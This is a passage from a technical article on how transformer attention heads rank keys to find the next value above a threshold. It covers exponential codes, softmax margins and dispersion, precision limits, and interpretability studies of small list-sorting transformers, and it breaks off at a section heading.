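For threshold 2, the five keys must come in the order 3, 5, 6, 9, 2. A rank-one head that can produce this order can produce only one other, its reverse, 2, 9, 6, 5, 3. The head fails at threshold 3 because 5 must come first there, and neither order begins with 5.

The same thing happens for any two thresholds s < t if there is a key at or below s, another above s but not above t, and a third above t. At threshold s, the third key must rank between the other two. A rank-one head that ranks it there can never rank it first, as it must at threshold t.

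Whether keys can be missing from a text matters here. If every text contained the same five keys, a rank-one head could select the right key for thresholds 2 and 3 by placing 3 and 5 at opposite ends of its line. But in a text without 5, that head would select the wrong key, because the other keys are in the wrong order.

### Aiming a little above the threshold

For a query of 3, the quadratic lift from the previous section ranks the keys 3, 2, 5, 6, 9, putting both unwanted keys ahead of 5. Deleting the 3 from the text wouldn't help, because 2 is closer to 3 than 5 is.

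One possible fix is to aim at t + c, where c is a fixed offset that W can add. The table shows which key ranks first for each of three offsets, with errors in bold.

| Threshold | Successor | c = 0.6 | c = 1.4 | c = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **5** |
| 3 | 5 | **3** | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | **6** | **6** | 9 |

With the small offset, the target for threshold 3 is 3.6, which is 0.6 from key 3 and 1.4 from key 5. With the large offset, the target for threshold 2 is 4.4, which is closer to key 5 than to key 3.

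An offset of 1.75 happens to select the right key for all four thresholds, but it fails once the keys change. For threshold 3, the target is 4.75, so if the text also contains a 4, the head selects 5 instead of 4. If the text lacks 5 and 6, the head selects 3 instead of 9.

No offset c works for every subset, because c must be below 1.5 to rank t + 1 ahead of t + 2 but above 1.5 to rank t + 3 ahead of t. The equal spacing of the keys causes this conflict, so letting c vary with the threshold doesn't remove it.

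### Halving the spacing

The conflict disappears if each value is half as far from zero as the one before. Encode the value v as 2^(−v), so that 1, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Then rank the keys by how close their codes are to the target

y = 0.45·2^(−t).

The code reverses the number line and squeezes large values together near zero. Every value above the threshold is then closer to the target than the threshold is.

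Only the encoding has changed, so the quadratic lift still supplies the score. With x = 2^(−v), the key vector is (x, −x²), the query vector is (2y, 1), and the score is

2yx − x².

The score matrix has rank two. The table below shows the results for each key at threshold 3, where the target is 0.05625. The third column shows each code divided by 2^(−3), so the target on that scale is 0.45. The last column shows each score multiplied by 64.

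| Key | Code | Code ÷ 2^(−3) | Distance from 0.45 | Score × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.01563 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.016 | 0.434 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.55 | −2.200 |

The order is 5, 6, 9, 3, 2, as the task demands.

The same calculation proves the result for every threshold. Measure all codes in units of 2^(−t). The value v then sits at 2^(t−v), which depends only on how far v is from t:

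| Value | Code in units of 2^(−t) | Distance from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| t + 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| t + 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| t + 3 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| t + 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3875 |
| Larger values | Falling towards 0 | Rising towards 0.45 |
| t | 1 | 0.55 |
| t − 1 | 2 | 1.55 |
| t − 2 | 4 | 3.55 |

Above the threshold, the distance grows with the value but stays below 0.45. At or below the threshold, it is at least 0.55. So for any t and n, the order is t + 1, t + 2 and so on up to n, followed by all the other values.

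The start marker also fits into the ordering if its code is 0, which makes its key vector (0, 0). Its distance from the target is exactly 0.45 units, so it comes after n and before t. Its score is zero for every query, while keys above the threshold have positive scores and the rest have negative ones.

Any factor above 0.375 and up to 0.5 would give the right order, not just 0.45. At 0.375, t + 1 and t + 2 tie, and above 0.5, t ranks ahead of values far above it. The construction requires whole numbers. For threshold 3, a key at 3.1 would sit at 0.93 units and rank behind 5, so finer values would need a finer code.

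### How fast the spacing has to shrink

Halving is more than the task requires, but the spacing can't shrink much more slowly. Let p(v) be any code that decreases as v grows, and suppose the head again ranks keys by closeness to a target. The target must be closer to p(t + 1) than to p(t + 2), and closer to p(n) than to p(t). A suitable target exists exactly when

p(t) − p(t + 1) > p(t + 2) − p(n).

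For each threshold t, the gap between the codes for t and t + 1 must therefore exceed the distance between the codes for t + 2 and n. Equal gaps satisfy this only if n is at most t + 2. The code 1/v fails at threshold 2 once n reaches 12, because the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 is then no larger than the distance from 1/4 to 1/12.

If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the condition holds for every n when that fraction is at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. For gaps without a fixed ratio, the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, give a lower bound on the span, because the distance from p(t) to p(n) must exceed the sum of the distances from p(t + 1) and from p(t + 2) to p(n). For the values 1 to 50, the codes must span more than 7.7 billion times the smallest gap. This bound covers only codes that keep the values in order along a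 line and rank them by distance, so another rank-two layout might do better.

### The published version, for positions

The exponential spacing comes from the hard-attention constructions of Barceló and colleagues, who use it for positions so that a transformer can evaluate statements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences. One of its operators is "until". "φ until ψ" is true at position i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to j.

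To check this, a head has to find the first position at or after i that has a certain property. Their encoder has no mask, so the score must also rank positions before i last. Their score subtracts 10 from every position without the property and ranks the others by a cosine. Each step between their position angles is half the previous one, so the cosine ranks position j by how close 2^(−j) is to 2^(−i).

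In units of 2^(−i), the current position is at distance 0, the next at 0.5, the one after that at 0.75, and later ones approach 1. The previous position is at distance 1, and the one before it is at 3. Every later position therefore ranks above every earlier one.

The exponential code and the proof by comparing distances come from that paper. Its query points at the current position's code, which is right for "at or after" but would select the threshold itself in the strict successor task. This section adapts and extends the paper's idea by applying the code to values, moving the target to 0.45 of the threshold's code, and deriving the limit on how slowly the gaps can shrink, none of which the paper does.

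The paper's parity term excludes the current position when the head should select the next one. This works because every position is present. It would fail with values, where some may be missing. With a threshold of 3 and no key at 4, the term would favour even keys, so the head would select 6 over 5.

The proof for "until" contains a small error. It uses the head to find the first position where φ fails, then checks whether ψ holds there. If ψ held earlier, while φ was still true, the "until" statement is true but the check can come out false. The head should find the first position where φ fails or ψ holds. This changes which positions lose points but not the position code.

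Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, use the correct condition and don't need an exponential code. Their head has a mask that hides all earlier positions, so the score only has to rank the remaining ones. In a text of length n, they use

6n·(match − j/(2n)) = 6n·match − 3j,

where match is 1 for a position that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Two neighbouring candidates differ by 3 at any text length, enough for a softmax head to get within 0.2 of the correct yes-or-no answer. A later layer can round off the error.

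When the threshold applies to values rather than positions, a mask can't exclude the keys below it, because a mask hides tokens by position and those keys can be anywhere in the text. The score itself has to separate keys below the threshold from those above it.

### What the exponential code costs

The running example barely works under softmax. For threshold 3, key 5 leads key 6 by about 0.001 and gets 20.2% of the weight, compared with 20% for an equal share.

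The lead of a successor m steps above the threshold over the next value is

4^(−t)·(0.45·2^(−m) − 0.75·4^(−m)).

The factor 4^(−t) appears because the codes around t are about 2^(−t) in size and the score is quadratic in them. Multiplying the query vector by 4^t cancels this factor and gives (0.9·2^t, 4^t). For threshold 3, the query is (7.2, 64). The second entry is about a million for threshold 10 and about 1.1 trillion for threshold 20.

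Layer normalisation makes this harder. If these two numbers are the only entries in the query token's vector, rescaling the vector to a standard length returns it almost to its previous direction and size, whatever t is. W would then have to supply one common factor large enough for the highest threshold in use.

Even with 4^t cancelled, the lead shrinks as the successor moves away from the threshold:

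| Steps from threshold to successor | Lead over the next value | Further factor for a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.0656 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.0445 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.0068 | 146 |
| 10 | 0.00044 | 2,279 |
| 20 | 0.0000004 | 2.3 million |

From three steps on, each extra step roughly halves the lead. The 0.75·4^(−m) term makes the lead at one step smaller than at two. Replacing the factor 0.45 with 0.475 would raise the one-step lead to 0.05 but halve the start marker's lead over the threshold, from 0.1 to 0.05.

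For average-hard attention, in which tied keys share the weight, Yang, Chiang and colleagues report that published constructions generally have leads that shrink no faster than a small power of the text length. The exponential code is much worse by this measure. Whether it is a legitimate construction depends on the assumed precision. In their collection, Yang and colleagues let the precision of computed values grow with the length of the text, which makes the code acceptable. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) instead assumes a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, and calls this more realistic than the unlimited or growing precision in earlier work, including that of Barceló and colleagues. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, whose largest number is 65,504, the entry 4^t overflows at t = 8.

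### One direction for each value

A head with more directions can avoid these tiny differences. If each value has its own axis, every threshold can have its own list of n scores, one per value.

*Positional Attention* (2024) uses this freedom to prove that a head can reproduce any pattern in which each query selects one key. The query matrix stores a score of T for the wanted key and −T for all the others, and a large enough T brings the softmax weights as close to that pattern as desired. The proof covers a fixed set of positions that are all present. These scores aren't enough when some values may be missing. For threshold 3, the value 4 would get the score T, but the running example lacks that value, so all five keys would tie at −T.

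The list has to contain the full order. One choice is

- −v for each value v above t
- −v − n for each value v at or below t.

With n = 9 and threshold 3, the keys 5, 6, 9, 2 and 3 score −5, −6, −9, −11 and −12. Key 5 gets 72% of the weight and key 6 gets 26%. For any threshold and any n, each key scores at least 1 higher than the next and no score is below −2n, so the magnitudes of the scores grow only in proportion to the range of values.

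Selecting the smallest key above a threshold takes a lexicographic score like the one for "most recent match". A key matches if its value v is above the threshold t, and the value also determines the order among matching keys. Ordering by value needs only one direction. Testing the threshold needs many, because the table that records whether v is above t is a staircase of ones and zeros whose n rows, for thresholds 0 to n − 1, are linearly independent.

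A head of rank 64 can order up to 65 values freely. With several hundred values it can't, so its weights have to be a compromise, whether they are designed by hand or learned in training. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that consecutive values become harder for one attention layer to tell apart as the range grows.

### The largest key below a threshold

The predecessor task requires the order t − 1, t − 2, …, 1, followed by everything at or above t. Reversing the code solves it, with v encoded as 2^v and the target set at 0.45·2^t. In units of 2^t, the values t − 1, t − 2 and t − 3 are encoded as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the threshold as 1, and larger values as 2, 4 and so on. These are the same numbers as before, so the same proof applies.

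For threshold 5, the query vector is (28.8, 1) and the key vectors are (2^v, −4^v). Key 3 scores 166.4, key 2 scores 99.2, and key 5 scores −102.4, with 6 and 9 far below. Key 3 now leads by a wide margin without any scaling of the query, but the key vectors are large instead, with (512, −262,144) for key 9. Using 2^(n−v) in place of 2^(−v) makes the same exchange in the successor task.

The coin task allows a coin equal to the amount left, so the threshold itself must rank first when present. Doubling the target to 0.9·2^t achieves this. With 6 left to pay and coins of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the distances in units of 2^6 are 0.8375, 0.775, 0.4, 0.1 and 7.1, so the head selects the 6.

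If the keys 1 to n carry the successor code 2^(−v), no target gives the predecessor order for a threshold of 4 or above, because the codes of the smaller values are too far apart. Handling both directions therefore requires a second, mirrored code with its own pair of coordinates or its own head.

Predecessor queries on positions can be much easier. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses them to work out the binary digits of a position. For position 13, one head attends to 12, the latest multiple of 4. Since 12 isn't a multiple of 8, the fours digit of 13 is 1. For every query position, the dot product for the wanted position is at least 1/2 higher than for any other. But the multiples of 4 are evenly spaced, so the construction doesn't have to handle an arbitrary set of missing keys.

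## How far apart the scores must be

A softmax head can rank the right key first and still give it little more weight than the others. With the exponential code, key 5 came first at threshold 3 but got only 20.2% of the weight among five keys. Whether an ordering is usable depends on the margin, which is the right key's score minus the highest score among the other keys.

### From margin to weight

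Suppose the wanted key has N competitors and each scores at least γ lower. Each competitor's weight is then at most e^(−γ) times the wanted key's, so

weight off the wanted key ≤ N·e^(−γ) / (1 + N·e^(−γ)) ≤ N·e^(−γ).

A margin of ln(N/ε) is enough to keep this below ε. The bound is nearly exact when all the competitors tie just below the wanted key. The table gives the margin needed in that case.

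| Competitors | For half the weight | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 5.69 | 8.01 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 9.20 | 11.51 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.81 | 16.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 18.41 | 20.72 |

A hundred times as many competitors always costs another 4.6 units, which is cheap if the head can produce scores of that size.

In the small models trained to find the largest number, the score rose by 1.236 per unit, so the largest number got 53% of the weight against three competitors one unit lower. Against a hundred such competitors, it would get about 3%. To get 99% against a hundred competitors equal to one another, it would have to exceed them by eight units.

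Adding keys reduces the winner's weight much less when the competitors' scores are spread out. If each key in the ranking scores γ below the one before, the competitors' combined weight is at most 1/(e^γ − 1) times the winner's, however many there are. With γ = 1.236, the winner keeps at least 70.9% of the total weight. The required gap grows with the logarithm of N when many keys tie or nearly tie for second place.

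### Margins at a fixed length

A designer can enlarge any margin by multiplying all the queries, so a fair comparison of encodings has to fix the lengths of the vectors. Let the keys and queries have length at most one, and let the values be 1 to n. Five of the encodings from earlier sections then have these margins:

- For "largest", n evenly spaced points on a line from −1 to 1 are 2/(n − 1) apart.
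- For "nearest", n points around a full circle are 2π/n apart in angle, so an exact match leads its neighbour by 1 − cos(2π/n), or about 2π²/n².
- For an exact match with one direction per value, the wanted key scores 1 and the others 0.
- For the successor with one direction per value, the query lists n evenly spaced scores. Centred on zero with a step of s, they have squares that add up to s²·n(n² − 1)/12. Setting this sum to one gives a step of about 3.5/n^1.5.
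- For the successor with the exponential code, the closest comparison is between the two largest values at threshold n − 2. Scaling the longest key to length one makes that lead about 1.5·4^(−n).

The last column of the table gives the factor by which the scores must grow to guarantee the top key 99% of the weight against 99 competitors.

| Task and encoding | Rank | Smallest margin | n = 10 | n = 100 | Factor at n = 100 |
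|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, line | 1 | 2/n | 0.22 | 0.020 | 455 |
| Nearest, circle | 2 | 2π²/n² | 0.19 | 0.0020 | 4,657 |
| Exact match, one direction per value | n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Successor, one direction per value | n | 3.5/n^1.5 | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 2,653 |
| Successor, exponential code | 2 | 1.5·4^(−n) | 0.0000014 | 9 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁶¹ |

These factors allow for repeated values. If each value appears only once, the line needs only half its factor. On the circle, ordinary numbers must fit within half a turn for the head to rank them all by distance, which cuts the margin to about a quarter of its size.

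At least some of these tasks have better encodings. For exact matches, n equally separated unit vectors (the corners of a regular simplex) give a margin of n/(n − 1), slightly above one. For the successor, the improvement is larger but appears only when n is large.

It starts from a way to test whether a value exceeds the threshold using vectors with few 1s. Suppose n is 8. Divide the values into halves, quarters and single values, and give each of these blocks its own coordinate. The key for 6 has a 1 for each block that contains it, namely 5–8, 5–6 and 6 itself. The query for threshold 3 has a 1 for the blocks 4 and 5–8, which together cover the values above 3. Each value above the threshold lies in exactly one of the query's blocks and scores 1, and every other value scores 0. No vector has more than three 1s, so when the vectors are scaled to length one, the two groups' scores are at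 least 1/3 apart. In general they are at least 1/log₂ n apart.

Adding a small term that favours lower values puts the keys above the threshold in the right order. With the best split of the available length between the two terms, the margin is about 2/(n·(2 log₂ n + 1)). For n = 1,024 values, this margin is slightly smaller than with evenly spaced scores, but for about a million values it is 14 times larger.

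### What dimension buys

A circle with 1,000 values has a margin of only 0.00002. In 64 dimensions, a rough calculation gives 1,000 random unit vectors a margin of about 0.45 for exact matches, even for the two closest vectors. Two dimensions are enough to select any single key in exact arithmetic, but the other 62 make the selection robust.

Bangachev and colleagues study this trade-off in general. They define a margin of m to mean that each query's wanted keys score m or more and all other keys score −m or less, so the gap between the groups is 2m. When each query has a single wanted key, they show that m can't exceed n/(3n − 4). For large n, this limits m to about 1/3 and the gap to about 2/3. That gap is smaller than the 1 in the table above because their definition puts the dividing line at zero for every query, whereas softmax allows the line to differ between queries.

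If the queries must put every possible set of k keys on top, the best m in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k) when k is large but small compared with n. The square root arises because a query that points equally along k separate axes scores each wanted key at 1/√k and the others at 0.

Weller and colleagues use a packing argument to find a lower limit on the dimension d. If two queries must select different sets of keys, some key scores at least m for one query and at most −m for the other, so the query vectors are at least 2m apart. At most (1 + 1/m)^d such vectors fit in d dimensions, and each set needs its own vector. With m = 0.25, selecting any pair from 1,000 keys requires at least 9 dimensions, and selecting any pair from a billion keys requires at least 26.

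Conversely, a 2002 theorem by Ben-David, Eiron and Simon guarantees correct signs in a dimension proportional to log(nN)/m², where N is now the number of queries and m is the best margin in any dimension. The proof randomly projects the vectors that achieve this margin into fewer dimensions, keeping every query-key product accurate to within m. The signs stay correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the margin stays as large. If every set of k keys has its own query, log N is about k log n, so the dimension grows like k² log n.

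Bangachev and colleagues prove that a dimension proportional to log(min(n, N))/m² is enough to keep nearly the whole margin. For sets of k keys, this is k log n. They project only the keys and then show that suitable queries must exist. Their test is close to the convex hull condition described earlier. A unit query with margin m exists exactly when the convex hull of the keys, with the sign of every unwanted key reversed, is at least m away from the origin.

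The hull contains infinitely many points, but each lies close to an average of a limited number of its corners, so the projection only has to preserve the lengths of finitely many averages. The number of corners required for each average depends on m and not on the number of queries, which is why the result need not depend on N.

A matching lower bound shows that the largest possible margin on all sets of k keys requires a dimension proportional to k log(n/k), which is also sufficient. The packing argument gave a lower bound that was smaller by a factor of about log k.

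The result describes growth rates and is of little use for a head of rank 64. With the constants in the proof, keeping half of a 0.25 margin for pairs among 1,000 keys would take roughly ten million dimensions, but 1,001 dimensions, one per key plus one extra, already achieve a margin of 0.26. The best margin in much lower dimensions is still unknown. For those pairs in five dimensions, it is only known to be at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

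A large enough margin also lets larger sets of the same keys come out on top. Suppose that every pair of keys can come out on top with m = 0.25. For any set of three keys, adding the queries for its three pairs gives each member a score of at least 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5 and every other key a score of at most −0.75. So every set of three can also come out on top.

The margin between scores can shrink as a grid grows, even if the number of coordinates stays fixed. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read a grid of cells as one long sequence. It proves that a position score can rank the required cells first with a number of coordinates that doesn't depend on the size of the grid. For one required cell, the spatial part of the score takes two coordinates per axis. If each pair of coordinates places the cells on a circle, the required cell outscores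 its neighbour by about 2π²/W² on an axis of W cells. Doubling the width of the grid would then require scores four times as large to keep the same lead.

### Bounded scores on long lists

A trained head has a limited range of scores, and the list can keep growing. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove what happens then. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every key's weight among n keys lies between

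e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n.

The upper limit follows because the numerator of the softmax is at most e^(highest score), while each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(lowest score). For a fixed δ, every weight therefore falls towards zero as n grows, an effect called dispersion.

The paper's main theorem applies this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary, which makes the set of possible token vectors bounded. Attention only averages vectors, and the feed-forward layers are continuous, so the vectors stay bounded in every layer, however long the text is. The spread of the scores therefore has a fixed maximum, and every head that attends to the whole text must disperse.

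The same argument applies to any position code that stays bounded, and to rotary embeddings, since rotation doesn't change a vector's length. It doesn't cover ALiBi or the parabola (2j, −j²), whose scores spread further apart as the text grows. With query-key normalisation and a single multiplier g, the spread is at most 2g.

The spread in real models can be small. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of the language model Gemma 2B, with a range from 2.28 to 14.78. If a head with the average spread gave one of 4,000 keys its highest score and all the others its lowest, that key would get only 6.9% of the weight. At a spread of 14.78 it would get 99.8%. The models trained to find the largest number spread their scores over about 78 units, 1.236 for each of 63 steps. A head with Gemma's average spread couldn't have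 put most of its weight on one token in the whole file, but one file doesn't show how far Gemma's heads could spread their scores if a task required it.

Veličković and colleagues consider a list with one large item and many copies of a smaller one. As the list grows, the large item's weight eventually falls below the machine epsilon (the gap between 1 and the next number the number format can represent). The head's output is then indistinguishable from its output for a list without the large item, provided the two items contribute vectors of similar size. A spread of 5.69 guarantees this beyond about 38,000 keys in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with an epsilon of 1/128, and beyond about 2.5 billion keys in the usual 32-bit format.

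Errors appear much sooner in practice. The researchers trained a one-head model on lists of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the model had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. The second row of results uses a correction described below.

| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
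| Accuracy, adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items the model is barely better than guessing, but this experiment is harder than the theorem requires. With n random priorities, the best item leads the runner-up by 1/(n + 1) on average. Going from 16 to 16,384 items shrinks that lead almost a thousandfold, while the logarithm of the number of competitors rises only from 2.7 to 9.7. Most of the extra difficulty therefore comes from the smaller lead rather than the larger number of competitors.

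### Making the scores larger

One remedy, which Veličković and colleagues trace to Chiang and Cholak (2022), among others, is to multiply the scores by ln n. A margin of γ becomes γ·ln n, so each competitor gets at most n^(−γ) times the winner's weight, and all of them together get less than n^(1−γ) times as much. If γ is above 1, their combined weight relative to the winner's falls towards zero as the list grows. With a margin of 1.236, the winner gets 75% of the weight against a hundred close competitors, instead of 3%, and 90% against 10,000.

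If γ is below 1, the weight still disperses, but more slowly. At a margin of 0.5 with 10,000 equal competitors, the winner gets about 1%. To prevent dispersal at that margin, the multiplier must be more than 2 ln n. In the experiment with random priorities, no constant multiple of log n would be enough, because the lead shrinks like 1/n.

Theoretical constructions often use stronger magnification. Yang and colleagues compare several lookup codes. The code with one axis per position and the parabola both have a lead of 1, so a factor of ln(n/ε) is enough. The layer-norm hash has a lead of about 2/n⁴ and needs a factor of about n⁴·ln(n/ε)/2. Yang and colleagues also describe position codes with higher powers of the position i, such as i³, which make scores grow quickly with the length of the text. For example, a head that looks one place back on the parabola can use the query (i(i − 1), i)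 instead of (i − 1, 1). This raises its lead from 1 to i, and the total weight on the other keys is then at most i·e^(−i), or about 0.00000004 at position 20.

Multiplying every score by the same factor above one leaves their order unchanged, so if a wrong item scores highest, it gets even more weight. Veličković and colleagues point out that setting a trained model's temperature to zero, which amounts to hard attention, can lower its accuracy because a wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Their adaptive temperature is a more cautious method. It sharpens the weights according to how evenly they are spread, by an amount fitted to examples in which the right item didn't score highest. The gains in the table are small. Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of a set of thirty algorithmic tasks when the researchers fine-tuned it with the adaptive temperature. They still call the method ad hoc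 and say that their theorem applies to it too.

### Rounding

Scaling up the scores increases the effect of rounding errors in the vectors by the same factor as the margin, so larger scores don't protect an ordering from those errors. The margin should therefore be measured with vectors of length one. In the standard 16-bit format, rounding moves a vector by at most about 1/2,048 of its length. With both vectors rounded, each score can change by 2/2,048 and the difference between two scores by 4/2,048, or about 0.002. A margin above this is safe if the head adds up the products at higher precision. The margin stays large enough for up to 1,024 values on a line but only 100 on a circle.

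This is a worst-case guarantee, and some codes do better. For instance, the powers of two in the exponential code are exact in binary floating point as long as they stay within the format's range.

Bangachev and colleagues give a more general estimate of the precision that a margin m requires. They replace every d-dimensional vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of unit vectors, and show that a list of at most (1 + 8/m)^d entries preserves at least half the margin. Storing an entry's position in the list therefore takes about log₂(1 + 8/m) bits per dimension. That is about 5 bits for m = 0.25, and about 47 for the five-dimensional encoding of pairs among 1,000 keys, whose guaranteed margin is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

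## What models trained to sort and to find the minimum do

A transformer that writes a sorted list one token at a time has to answer a successor query at almost every step. For example, given the input 5, 2, 9, 3, 6 and a separator token, the model must write 2, 3, 5, 6, 9. At the separator it must find the smallest number in the list, and after that the successor of the number it has just written. The numbers already written are also keys, but none is greater than the query, so the successor order ranks them below every number still to be written.

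This works only if no number repeats. If the list contains two 5s, the number after 5 may be another 5, and a head that compares only values can't count the copies the model has already written. Most of the experiments below therefore use lists without repeats.

In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained transformers to sort lists of up to 20 numbers. With standard training, accuracy on lists of 100 was below 1%. Training the same network to identify successors as a side task raised that accuracy, which suggests that standard training doesn't teach the successor query well enough for long lists.

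### A sorter with one attention layer

In *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023), McDougall asked readers to work out how a small model trained to sort numbers does so. The model has one attention layer with two heads and no feed-forward layer. According to his solution in *Mech Interp Challenge November*, each number in the output attends to the first larger number in the list and copies it.

Two groups had found much the same thing in January of that year. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly describe models that search among the larger tokens and give more weight to closer ones. They saw this most clearly in models with a single head. Qi and Zhong, in a project at a machine-learning bootcamp, tabulated a one-head model's scores for every pair of numbers from 0 to 14. Keys above the query scored higher than keys below it, and among the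 keys above, those closest to the query tended to score highest, which is roughly the successor order.

### Right answers from a wrong ranking

McDougall also found that the key with the highest attention score is often the wrong one. When three numbers x < y < z are close together, x often attends more to z than to y, but the model still outputs y. This happens because attending to a number raises that number's output score a lot, raises the scores of slightly smaller numbers a little, and lowers the scores of slightly larger ones.

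Some invented figures show how far this can go. Suppose full attention to a number adds 10 to its own output score, adds 2 to the candidate just below it and subtracts 2 from the candidate just above. If the head puts 45% of its weight on y and 55% on z, then

- y gets 0.45·10 + 0.55·2 = 5.6
- z gets 0.55·10 − 0.45·2 = 4.6.

The model outputs y as long as y gets more than 40% of the weight, so z's attention score can exceed y's by up to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, without causing an error.

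Qi and Zhong found a different kind of misranking. Their lists contained 10 of the 15 possible numbers, so the largest possible gap between neighbours in the sorted list was 6, which occurs in only nine of the 3,003 possible lists. For those gaps, the head wrongly scored the query's own value above its successor, yet the model sorted all 3,003 lists correctly. They think it succeeded because all those lists were in the training data. The input with the highest loss was one of the nine, the numbers 0 and 6 to 14.

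A model can even sort without ranking the keys at all. Qi and Zhong trained another one-head model without a causal mask, in which each output position had to give the number of the corresponding rank. Except at the first position, the head spread its weight almost evenly over the numbers 0 to 8 in the list, and gave the start marker more weight at later positions. Counting positions from zero, the output score of a candidate x at position k is roughly

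(k + 0.5)·x + the sum of min(0, a − x) over all numbers a in the list.

The score rises with x until more than k numbers in the list lie below x, and then it falls. For the running example and k = 2, the candidates 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 score 5, 6.5, 7.5, 7 and 2.5, so the model outputs 5, the third smallest. Qi and Zhong tested this model on a million further lists, and it sorted two of them wrongly. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a head has learned the successor order, and checking this requires looking at the scores.

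### How two heads divide the values

McDougall's two heads share the work unevenly. One handles values from about 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tracked how this division arises. They trained the same kind of model on lists of 10 different numbers between 0 and 50, using 96-dimensional token vectors and two 48-dimensional heads. Within about a hundred steps the model learned to sort, with both heads copying overlapping sets of numbers. Later the heads separated, each copying only certain blocks of neighbouring values.

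Rank doesn't make this division necessary. By Cover's result, a head of rank 48 can put 49 keys, nearly all of the 51 values, in any order. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier post by the same researchers, reports that a model with only one such head also reaches 100% accuracy after about 100 steps.

In their explanation, the score for a given query is highest just above the query's value and falls as the key's value increases. If the list continues 10, 12, 15, the query 10 must prefer 12 to 15, and those two scores differ by about three times the slope. A head whose scores only have to keep falling over a short block of values can have a steeper slope for the same overall size of weights.

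Urdshals and Urdshals tested this by varying the lists. The smaller the average gap between neighbours in the sorted lists, the steeper the slope and the smaller the blocks. As the mean gap rises from 2 to 10, the slope, measured relative to the size of the scores, falls by a factor of nearly five, but a line fitted to the product of slope and mean gap rises only from about 0.48 to about 0.51. Training seems to increase a typical successor's lead over the next number only up to a certain amount. The researchers didn't change the slope directly, and their calculation treats the falling scores as a straight line and ignores variation in the gaps.

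The model does worse on unusual gaps, as expected if typical gaps set the slope. With 10 numbers drawn from 51, neighbours are 4.7 apart on average and more than 20 apart only about 0.35% of the time. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the pairs of query and key values into nine regions, according to which head copies the key and which block of values each number belongs to. The table shows the regions that occur in training. A positive slope means that smaller keys score higher, as they should. The last column gives a typical probability for the right number, calculated from the model's average loss.

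| Region | Share of training steps | Slope (× 10⁻⁴) | Probability of the right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five regions with keys just above the query | 99.1% | 2.6 to 8.2 | 96 to 98% |
| Long gaps, first region | 0.41% | 0.04 | 54% |
| Long gaps, second region | 0.25% | 3.6 | 56% |
| Long gaps, third region | 0.24% | −3.3 | 74% |

In one of the long-gap regions the scores are almost flat, and in another they are reversed. McDougall also reports that his model fails on lists with large jumps. These heads have learned the part of the successor order that is common in training lists, and their ordering elsewhere is close to arbitrary.

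### When one head subtracts

The heads don't always divide the values between them. On lists with small and fairly even gaps, Urdshals and Urdshals found that both heads attended to the same keys over the whole range, but one copied the numbers it attended to and the other lowered their output scores. They call the second behavior copy suppression, after a similar mechanism in the language model GPT-2. On lists with still more even gaps, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other's contribution shrank to almost nothing.

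| Mean gap | Variance of the gaps | Outcome with two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
| 2.7 | 3.9 | Heads divide the values |
| 5.1 | 6.8 | One head sorts |
| 5.2 | 8.2 | Copy suppression |
| 5.2 | 10.8 | Heads divide the values |

The table shows some of the datasets. Among datasets with a similar mean gap, as the gaps become more varied, the trained models go from having a single working head to copy suppression, and then to dividing the values between heads.

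Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged, slightly raised the loss, and made the model's predictions less confident. So two heads can rank the keys in the same order and push the model's output in opposite directions.

In the model with three heads, two split the range of values between them and the third did copy suppression. In the model with four, one head did copy suppression. After about 150,000 training steps, another head took over the whole range and did most of the sorting, while the remaining two made small adjustments. Urdshals and Urdshals checked only three random seeds for the standard two-head model, so the details of these larger models may depend on chance.

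### One attention layer or two

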